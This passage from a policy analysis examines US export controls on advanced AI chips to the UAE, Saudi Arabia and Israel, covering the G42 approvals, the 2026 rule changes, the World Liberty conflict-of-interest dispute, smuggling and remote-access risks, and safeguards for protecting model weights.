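G42's order would have exceeded the whole country's allowance by more than half. G42 could have applied for a special status for trusted data-centre operators, which required strict security and carried a separate allowance rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. American cloud companies had their own status, but could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country in the middle group, so a company would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide to put 1 GW in Abu Dhabi.

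Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, his administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. This put the order back under the 2023 requirement, and Israel's buyers again needed no licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes new guidance, issued with the announcement, on the training of Chinese AI models and on warning signs of diversion.

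But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, objected that BIS should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to both houses. Holland & Knight (2026) expected the GAO's decision to have little practical effect, since the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, but thought it had added to exporters' confusion.

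### The agreements of May and November 2025

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with each government. In May 2025 it signed an AI cooperation framework with the UAE, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. At 2.3 kW each, 500,000 Blackwell chips need about 1.15 GW of power, so imports at that rate would fill the planned 5 GW campus in a little over four years.

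Under the framework, exporters still had to apply for a licence for each sale, and the first licences went to American companies. Microsoft received one in September 2025 for GB300s with the computing power of 60,400 A100s, or about 8,400 GB300s based on total processing performance (TPP).

In November, the Commerce Department approved G42's own order, allowing G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or their equivalent. Both companies had to accept security and reporting requirements. G42's allotment was about a third of what it would have received in one year under the preliminary figure. Saudi Arabia signed its own AI memorandum with Washington that month, which briefly put the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the same position. Israel needed no such agreement to buy chips.

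In May 2026, a year after the framework and six months after G42's approval, the UAE's ambassador announced that the first chips under the new partnership had arrived, but did not say how many. Microsoft already had GPUs in the country.

It is unclear how much of Humain's approval is left. Its October 2026 plan with Nvidia covers about 27,000 GPUs, fewer than the 35,000 in its approval, but 21,000 of these are Vera Rubins, which are considerably faster than GB300s. If Commerce counts by computing power, as the word "equivalent" suggests, Humain may need another licence to take them all.

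### A dollar in America for a dollar at home

The UAE promised matching investment in exchange for its framework. According to the White House's announcement in May 2025, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This was in addition to an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Bloomberg reported that BIS issued its first permits under the framework only after the Emiratis had made concrete plans for dollar-for-dollar investment.

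At the costs per gigawatt given earlier, the UAE would have to invest $6.4 billion to $10 billion in the United States to match the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, and 25 times as much to match the full campus. The UAE would own the assets and earn rent from them, so the investment would not be a fee.

How hard the UAE's matching commitment is to keep depends on what counts toward it. On paper, MGX and its partners matched the entire Abu Dhabi campus when they bought Aligned Data Centers, but buying a company does not by itself add servers in America. Core42 is adding servers there. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that Core42 is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis. Together, the two sites' 80 MW would roughly match G42's 35,000 GB300s. The governments have not published the formula, so outsiders cannot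 check whether the UAE is ahead or behind.

### What the rule of 10 July 2026 changed

BIS stopped treating the UAE as a country of concern in its July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which moved the country from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Most of the rule concerns goods other than chips. The UAE government and approved companies can now obtain some military items, satellites and equipment for oil production or nuclear power under Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that gives standing permission to exporters who meet certain conditions.

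On its own, the move to A:5 would have freed every company in the UAE to buy GPUs, because the 2023 requirement does not apply to A:5 countries. BIS prevented that. For the stricter class of chips it kept enforcing, for the UAE alone, the worldwide licence requirement in the diffusion rule that it had promised to abandon. For the slower class it wrote a new UAE requirement. It then exempted a list of buyers:

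| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced GPUs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud) and Core42 | No licence | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | – |
| All others | Licence, or a request to join the list | – |

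G42 could therefore have placed its order for 35,000 GB300s on 10 July without filing an application. The rule sets no maximum, though the unpublished framework may keep the preliminary figure of 500,000 chips a year as a ceiling.

The list has some important gaps. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies, so the oil company ADNOC would have to rent computing power from a listed company or seek approval itself. Anthropic is not listed either, so it could rent GPUs from Amazon or Google in the UAE but would need permission to bring in its own. The exemption automatically covers subsidiaries of the American companies, but G42's entry names only its cloud unit, so G42's subsidiary Khazna may need separate approval to receive the chips itself.

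A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments have no stated role in this procedure, unlike in ordinary licence applications, so more of the decision is left to people close to the president.

Listed buyers still face restrictions on end use. G42 needs a licence to receive chips on behalf of a company headquartered in China. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that the chips will be used to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) therefore disputes press reports that military goods, satellites and computing hardware had simply become licence-free for the UAE.

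BIS expects the rule to save about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. Buyers benefit mainly by saving time, because a developer can sign contracts for GPUs and a building together without waiting months to learn whether the GPU exports will be approved.

Semafor called this a status that no other Middle Eastern state enjoys, including Israel and Saudi Arabia. That is right for the rule as a whole but misleading for GPUs, because an Israeli start-up can still import them without a licence, while an Emirati start-up outside the list cannot. Saudi Arabia did fall behind the UAE. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Washington could revoke the Saudi licence for a particular product or user. She attributed the gap partly to closer Emirati defence ties and partly to the export-control officer whom BIS keeps in the UAE.

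### Must G42 become an American company?

The July rule's preamble contains a condition that export lawyers had never seen. If G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. Neither the preamble nor the regulation defines a US company. Registering a new parent company in Delaware might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to American investors.

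The regulation is stricter than the preamble. A note to the list ends both authorisations automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no reference to American ownership. On that wording alone, G42 would still need BIS to act before the deadline even if it restructured completely. Covington's lawyers read the note together with the preamble, and take them to mean that the authorisations lapse unless the companies become American.

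Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) adds that Bloomberg reported exploratory talks in September about selling a majority stake. G42 said only that it already had American shareholders and subsidiaries and was keeping its options under review. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring.

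Selling control to American owners would hurt G42's business as well as the UAE's prestige. G42 sells what it calls sovereign AI, computing power that foreign governments can rent while keeping legal and political control of their data. But American investigators with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the data is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the offer. The damage might be smaller than he suggests, because Core42 already sells a sovereign cloud that runs on Microsoft's software, and Microsoft is subject to the same warrants.

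Even if the authorisations lapsed, the campus could still get chips, because the exemption for the eight American companies has no end date. Oracle or OpenAI could import GPUs in their own names, and the two governments reserved most of the campus's computing power for American cloud companies. The Emirati company G42 would keep the buildings and the power supply, but would have to ask Washington again for the chips it wants to own. The deadline therefore gives Washington leverage over G42 in particular, which it could use to seek concessions on security or investment, or a stake in the company. The administration has already taken a stake in Intel.

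### The changes of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. The same regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It left the July arrangement for the UAE essentially unchanged. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a "new" licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for approved buyers, but the requirement mainly gives the July rule its own legal basis now that the diffusion rule is gone.

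The main new control covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed state. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or at most 330 GB300s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already above the threshold had 90 days to obtain a licence, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. The control also applies to G42, whether or not it keeps its exemption.

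Rescinding the diffusion rule also removed its controls on model weights, which would have required a licence for some transfers of the most advanced models. American developers therefore face one fewer obstacle to running such models in the Gulf.

Israel can still buy GPUs freely, but a new rule restricts its own chip designers. When a manufacturer such as TSMC makes an advanced processor, it must presume that the chip falls under the strict controls unless the designer has BIS's approval or counts as "authorized". Holland & Knight notes that designers with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, because Israel is outside groups A:1 and A:5, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption. The rule should matter much less to the Israeli teams of Nvidia and Amazon, whose parent companies are American, than to independent Israeli firms. Israel has far more chip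 designers than the UAE, but the UAE's move to A:5 gives Emirati designers a route to authorized status that Israeli ones lack.

### Why Washington agreed

The official explanation in the July rule begins by crediting the UAE with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Emiratis first lobbied against the war, then joined it after Iranian drones hit their country. They carried out dozens of air strikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Wall Street Journal report. After the war began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House and cited India as a precedent, because its trade status had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner. The UAE had received the same title in September 2024.

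BIS also cites trade, Emirati investment and the UAE's export controls. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argued that the UAE's new export status would make AI more secure and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

War service explains the timing of the July rule well, but not the direction of policy, because the framework and G42's first approval came before the war. The argument then was that if America refused to sell, the Gulf states would buy from Huawei and build their AI industries on Chinese technology. That argument has some merit over the long run, because customers rarely change suppliers once their software depends on one, but it is a weak account of what the UAE could have bought in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most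 200,000 AI chips in the year, most of them for China. The UAE's preliminary allowance alone was 500,000 chips, and Nvidia's chips were better than Huawei's. Washington could probably have asked for stricter terms without losing the sale.

### World Liberty and the other objections

Some critics object to sending the chips to the UAE in particular. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove it could keep a data centre secure. Others question whether so much computing power should be built outside the United States at all. The promised matching investment partly addresses this second objection, since it would add as much capacity at home, but it does not address Sobolik's concern about security.

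The most serious accusation concerns the business partnership between Sheikh Tahnoon, who controlled the main Emirati buyer of American chips, and the family of President Trump, whose administration licensed the chips. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's new cryptocurrency company. They bought the stake through an Abu Dhabi company called Aryam Investment 1. Trump's financial disclosures for 2025 list $263 million from the sale. In spring 2025, MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, also used World Liberty's digital dollar to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

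The Wall Street Journal revealed the stake in January 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees export controls, called it corruption and demanded that the administration reverse its chip sales to the UAE and that officials testify. In July, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a House hearing, "It smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme." The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Kessler testified that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives, and called the decision one of the administration's most significant achievements.

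No public evidence shows that the UAE got the chips in return for the purchase. It had sought them since the Biden years, and Humain received the same number, 35,000, in November 2025 without any known stake in World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect, because Saudi companies have had property deals with the Trump Organization. Only the UAE got the July rule, but only the UAE had both fought beside the United States and invested in World Liberty, so it is harder to tell whether the investment mattered. Kessler's denial covers only his own conversations, not what the president or his advisers took into account. The $263 million is a conflict of interest even without proof of a bargain, because it gives an official a private reason to favour one side.

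The dispute could affect supply. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Democratic lawmakers promised an investigation if they won control of Congress, and shortly afterwards Morrison Foerster reported predictions of intense congressional oversight. Mohammed Soliman told EnterpriseAM that he did not expect a full reversal, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. That seems right for the eight American companies. G42's exemption is more at risk, because it will expire even if Congress does nothing, and the administration would have to renew it publicly.

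## Can the chips and the models be kept from rivals?

Most licensed chips will probably stay where they are, because a large AI cluster is hard to move unnoticed. It is much harder to stop Chinese companies from using those chips over a network, or a foreign intelligence service from copying a model's weights, than to stop the chips from being moved. No public case proves that any of this has happened at a large AI site in the Gulf or Israel. That is only mildly reassuring, since the largest sites are still under construction and outsiders can check very little about them.

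How long the damage lasts depends on what is lost. A diverted GPU remains useful to its new owner for years, while access to rented computing power ends when the operator cuts the customer off. Nobody can take back copied model weights, though they lose value as developers release better models.

| Loss | Who could cause it | What a rival gains | Main safeguard | What the safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
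| Chips shipped onward | Buyer, reseller or freight agent | Hardware of its own | Inspections and location checks | Shell companies; chips that have gone offline |
| Chips used by remote access | Data-centre operator or middleman | Computing time | Customer checks | Hidden owners; small rentals at many sites |
| Weights copied | Intelligence service, insider or host state | The finished model | Encryption, guarded rooms, staff screening | Weights in use; legal orders to staff |

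### Chips shipped onward

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company with an innocent-looking purpose and send them on through another country. In one American case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. The US Justice Department said that Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 GPUs, about a third of the number in the cluster that trained Llama 3.1.

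Other cases are still accusations. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors allege that the group set out dummy machines to deceive inspectors. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Naharnet's *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026), but no court has ruled on the allegation. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

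The evidence about the Gulf is thinner. A source told Reuters in January 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. None of the cases above involves an accusation against a Gulf AI company. Little is known about how many chips are smuggled into China overall. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

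The UAE is an obvious place to look for smuggling because so much cargo passes through it. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register notes the risk that illicit buyers could exploit the country's logistics network, and points to the American export-control officer stationed there. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) adds that the UAE has the Gulf's only export-control system for dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), modelled largely on its nuclear controls. Emirati officials can use that system to stop a shipment, but they still have to find out which of thousands of small traders are lying about their customers.

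A running data centre is a poor source of stolen chips. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks weigh more than a tonne each and need liquid cooling and a very strong power supply, so a smuggler would have to find a buyer with a suitable building. Inspectors can also count them. At the ratio worked out earlier, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold about 1,200 racks. Suppose that 12 of them, or 1 percent, have disappeared. An inspector who picks 100 racks at random from the delivery records has this chance of finding at least one gap:

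1 − (1 − 100/1,200)¹² = about 65%

With 300 racks, the chance rises to 97 percent. An inspector could therefore catch even a small theft in a few days, if allowed to choose the racks and able to confirm that each one contains the right chips. Counting boxes is not enough, because some could be dummy servers like those alleged to have been used already.

Location verification replaces the visit with a measurement. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only this chip can answer, because it holds a secret key, and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go there and back:

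greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds × 100 km

A chip that responds to a server in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away. Chinese territory begins more than 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need over 20 milliseconds to respond. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method cannot locate a chip that has gone offline, although a sudden loss of contact is a reason to inspect the site. It also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, and it does not show who is using the chip.

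Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location-checking software for its customers. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for controlled chips and require exporters to report suspected diversion. The bill does not appear to have become law by the end of November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027.

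Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials were already hiding trackers in some shipments they considered risky. Hussain wants Washington and Abu Dhabi to make trackers an open part of their agreement and to base the size of each new shipment on the record of the last one. The idea is sensible, but it was easier to apply when every shipment needed a licence. G42 has not faced that regular check since July 2026, and the next fixed one comes when its exemption expires on 6 April 2027.

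### Chips used over a network

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get restricted computing power without importing chips. They rented capacity in data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Much of this was probably legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

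BIS now reads its existing controls more strictly. In the preamble to its November rule, it claims that they always covered a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that read the controls more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

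The new limit on what a data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence is low for a site as large as those in the Gulf. It is about 330 GB300s, less than 0.4 percent of the GPUs that would fill the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. An operator could exceed it with one medium-sized customer.

For training a large model, however, the permitted amount is small. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours of H100 time. The limit is about 760 H100s:

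30,840,000 ÷ 760 = about 40,600 hours, or 4.6 years

A Chinese company that stays below the limit at one site cannot train a frontier model there in any useful time, but it can still run finished models for many users or adapt smaller ones. The limit applies to each data centre, or each group of linked centres, rather than to the customer, so a company could rent 300 GB300s at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to use them together for one training run, because the GPUs have to exchange results constantly, but it could run separate experiments on them.

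Enforcement depends on customer checks. The exporter has to ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. As with chip sales, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries count as Chinese. A customer from a third country also counts as Chinese if it trains models for a Chinese company.

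The rule also covers chips that a data centre installed years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it later starts providing Chinese customers with more than the permitted amount of computing power, and that exporters must warn buyers of this. This may be the most useful part of the rule for the Gulf, because a site that opens with American tenants could look for other customers when a contract ends.

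Customer checks work only if the ownership records are true. A middleman with respectable owners can rent GPUs, train a model and hand the result to someone else. The operator can see how many GPUs a customer uses and for how long. A steady job across thousands of them looks like training, but the operator usually cannot see what the model is for. There is also an exemption for recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for users. Online shops and social networks run these systems on large numbers of GPUs, which can also train a language model. The operator has to file a report and ensure that the customer uses the GPUs for nothing else, which requires a closer look at the customer's work than most cloud contracts allow.

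It is uncertain whether the rule would survive a lawsuit. The 2018 export-control law gives BIS power over exports, but WilmerHale notes that the rule appears to extend that power to a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when the November rule appeared, and it too will lapse in January 2027 if the Senate does not act.

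The rule's origin also raises doubts about its enforcement. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. If BIS did not want the rule, it may not enforce it eagerly. However, Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that Congress raised the bureau's 2026 budget by 23 percent. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that the United States may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives host governments a reason to monitor their own data centres.

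Israeli buyers need no licence for GPUs, so the security and reporting conditions attached to Gulf licences never applied to them. The remote-access rule is now the main American check on who uses the 200,000 GPUs that private companies plan to install in Israel.

### G42, Saudi Arabia and China

Much depends on an operator's willingness to turn customers away, so its past relations with China are relevant. G42 had close ties with China. It used Huawei equipment, worked with Chinese companies on Covid testing and vaccine trials in 2020, and held shares in Chinese technology firms. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that the investment was conditional on G42 ending its partnerships with Huawei and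 other Chinese technology companies.

In early 2024 G42's investment arm, 42XFund, said that it had given up its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Reports later that year identified Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, as the fund's new manager. Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 and oversees the business network to which Lunate belongs. The transfer therefore formally separated G42 from the Chinese companies but left him with an interest in both. It does not show that any chip or model reached China, since a shareholder in ByteDance has no duty to supply it with GPUs.

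The most serious claims rest on secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot test them. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American agencies feared G42 could pass advanced technology to China. In January 2024 Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on the company. G42 denied the accusations. The department has since approved G42 as a buyer, which shows that officials accepted the risk, but the earlier warnings may still have been right.

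At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that when Washington raises concerns about Emirati transactions with China, the UAE works to address them. He added that Washington has such concerns about most of its partners, including Canada (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). His answer suggests that questions about particular deals continued after the removal of Huawei's equipment.

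Chinese software has also remained. An Abu Dhabi university worked with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras to launch K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights, so using them gives Alibaba no access to Emirati computers. This is not a leak, because the technology flows from China to the Gulf, though it may worry American companies that want to sell models.

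Saudi Arabia never made a comparable break. Huawei still supplies part of the 5G network of STC, the kingdom's main telecoms company, although Washington has objected since 2019. Aramco's venture fund invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024, months before the United States put Zhipu on its export blacklist. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* suggests that Washington may find such conditions harder to impose on Riyadh because the wider US-Saudi relationship is so large.

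The danger that Huawei's presence poses to Humain's GPUs can only be inferred. Maintaining a mobile network that carries encrypted traffic between users and data centres does not give a company access to a separate cluster, though it may reveal who is connecting and when. The larger concern is that Huawei has staff, contracts and official contacts in Saudi Arabia, any of which could help someone trying to break in. However, Humain still needs a licence for its advanced chips, so Washington can repeat and tighten its security conditions with each new Saudi order, which it can no longer do with G42's orders.

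### What G42 has promised and who checks it

G42 has made three sets of promises, none of them fully public. Microsoft's investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the two companies drew up with the American and Emirati governments. It covers physical and computer security, export rules and checks on customers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who joined G42's board, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. This is a real sanction, but Microsoft decides whether to use it and has its own business with G42 to protect.

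G42 calls the secure part of its data centres the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). G42 says that guards and software control who can enter, that it screens its staff, and that the system records what they do and keeps regulated chips apart from other work. The controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures. The catalogue has hundreds of measures for systems of very different importance, so a site that follows its principles could have strong security or ordinary security. In a statement carried by Medianet (2025), the company claims that the RTE has approval under Commerce Department guidelines. G42 does not name an outside auditor.

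In the newest promise, from February 2026, G42 said it intended to build a system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are authorised to do. The system would also use cryptography to track how much its regulated clusters compute, down to single tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). In principle this addresses remote access better than any visit could, because records of more work than the approved customers account for would show that somebody else is using the clusters.

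Helberg told Congress that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters, but he described it as a voluntary pilot. Its value depends on details that G42 has not published. G42 runs the computers that would produce the records, so an inspector would need a way to confirm that every chip is reporting. A token count shows how much a customer used but does not reveal whether the customer is a front for someone else.

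The July 2026 rule does not mention the RTE, the assurance agreement or the tracking system. Before July, the Commerce Department could enforce G42's security duties as conditions of a licence. G42 no longer needs a licence for new chips, so the department cannot enforce the duties that way for those chips, though the conditions on chips it bought earlier presumably still apply. The unpublished American-Emirati framework of May 2025 may contain the same duties, and the general bans on certain users and uses remain. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule's security risks. His testimony would be a good opportunity to ask whether the RTE is still binding.

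The United States has meanwhile dropped its own security standard for foreign data centres. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a special status for trusted foreign data centres, which operators could earn by disclosing their security arrangements and accepting American visits. The diffusion rule added baseline security duties that were due to take effect in January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, 2025). The November 2026 rule abolished the status altogether. Few operators had used it, but it publicly defined what a trusted data centre had to do, and no public standard has replaced it for the Gulf.

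Having American companies run the sites fills part of the gap. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle are to run the cluster, so they would see the traffic and decide who gets an account. They also have more to lose from a violation than a local landlord does. But G42 would still own the building and control its power supply and who enters. EnterpriseAM mentions a possible compromise in the dispute over G42's nationality: the company would put its most sensitive parts under American control, with a separate board. This might improve security more than a change of owners would, because it would settle who gives orders to the people inside the building.

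### Copying the weights

The weights are valuable but small enough to copy quickly. The 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B fit on a portable drive, and copying them over a 10-gigabit connection would take 11 minutes. A thief could then run the model on a single server.

One defence against theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. A long text answer takes up only about 4 kilobytes, so servers limited to 10 megabits per second can still send about 300 of them every second. Sending 810 gigabytes of weights at that rate would take seven and a half days, which gives the defenders time to notice. The limit does not stop someone with physical access to the machines, so the operator also needs guarded rooms and screened staff.

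In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 general ways to attack a model's weights. They also defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Typical resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
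| SL2 | Professional in search of easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state service, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state services, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels describe how likely a site is to stop an attack, so an SL3 site might still repel a state, and an SL5 site could still fail. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would take years and help from governments. The scale appears unchanged since then. Later work has concentrated on SL5, for which a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, has begun to draft detailed requirements.

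The relevant attackers for a frontier model in Abu Dhabi are those in the last two rows of the table. China's intelligence services would have an obvious interest, and Iran's might too. A developer that meets SL3 in California does not automatically meet it abroad, because it relies on a different building, guards and suppliers there. G42 claims no RAND level in its published description of the RTE, and neither OpenAI nor Oracle has announced one for Stargate UAE.

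Some model weights are already in the UAE. The Abu Dhabi government pilot described earlier runs OpenAI's models in Emirati data centres, so the weights must be there at least while the models run. Microsoft also said in October 2025 that it would begin processing Emirati customers' Copilot requests inside the UAE, and Copilot relies largely on OpenAI's models. Neither company has said which versions it keeps there. There is no public register of these deployments, and even less is public about Saudi Arabia and Israel. Falcon, K2 Think and other models with published weights do not matter here, since anyone can download them.

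Smith acknowledged the problem in 2024, telling Reuters that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with its own entry restrictions, to protect chips and weights. Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a GPU has to decrypt them to calculate. Newer Nvidia chips can keep the decrypted weights inside a protected area of the processor. This makes theft by an insider much harder, though an attacker who has physical possession of the machine for months may find a flaw.

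American export law no longer addresses whether a site is safe enough to host a developer's best model, because the diffusion rule's control on unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is gone. Developers can therefore decide for themselves, and they have a commercial reason to be optimistic about security.

A host state can order a company to hand over keys, forbid staff to leave or send police into the building, so it does not need to break in. Gulf governments have pressed foreign technology companies for access before. In August 2010 the UAE announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's encrypted message service unless the authorities got access to it. It dropped the threat in October, saying that the service now complied with Emirati rules, and never published the terms. No comparable case involving model weights has become public.

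Developers can keep the encryption keys in the United States and delete them remotely, leaving the host state with unreadable data. They can also keep their newest model at home and send an older one abroad, though local customers would then get a less capable model. Neither measure helps much if local employees face prison for refusing an order. The host's best reason not to seize a model is economic. The model would be outdated within a year or so, and the state would probably lose its supply of American chips and every foreign tenant. That deterrent is strong in peacetime for a state that wants foreign companies to trust its data centers. It would be weaker in a crisis, or if the state came to believe that Washington was about to cut it off anyway.

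American courts can use the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, to demand data that American companies hold on the same machines. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that this data includes the questions a ministry or an oil company puts to an AI model, which can reveal its plans. A Gulf government therefore has its own reason to want some control over the site, but each right of access it gains makes the model's weights a little harder to protect.

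### Would a refusal send the Gulf to Huawei?

The argument that a refusal would send Gulf buyers to Huawei was weak for 2025, because the company could make too few chips. Its plans for 2026 were larger. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. That is a plan and not a count of chips delivered. The 910C does roughly 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 12,800 TPP, against at least 36,000 for a GB300:

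600,000 × 12,800 ÷ 36,000 = about 213,000 GB300s

Even if Huawei met its plan and sold every 910C abroad, it could supply less than half of the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE expected from its preliminary agreement. The 70,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 and Humain equal a third of Huawei's planned output. Chinese developers also want Huawei's chips, and Beijing would be unlikely to leave them short to supply Abu Dhabi. When Huawei looked for customers in the Gulf in 2025, it reportedly offered only a few thousand older chips.

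A US refusal to sell chips to the Gulf in 2026 would mostly have left the Gulf with fewer chips. The argument that refused buyers will turn to China is stronger for models, because a Gulf ministry can download a good Chinese model today and run it on hardware it already owns. The argument will also get stronger for chips as Chinese factories improve, and a buyer that Washington refused in 2026 might become Huawei's first large foreign customer a few years later.

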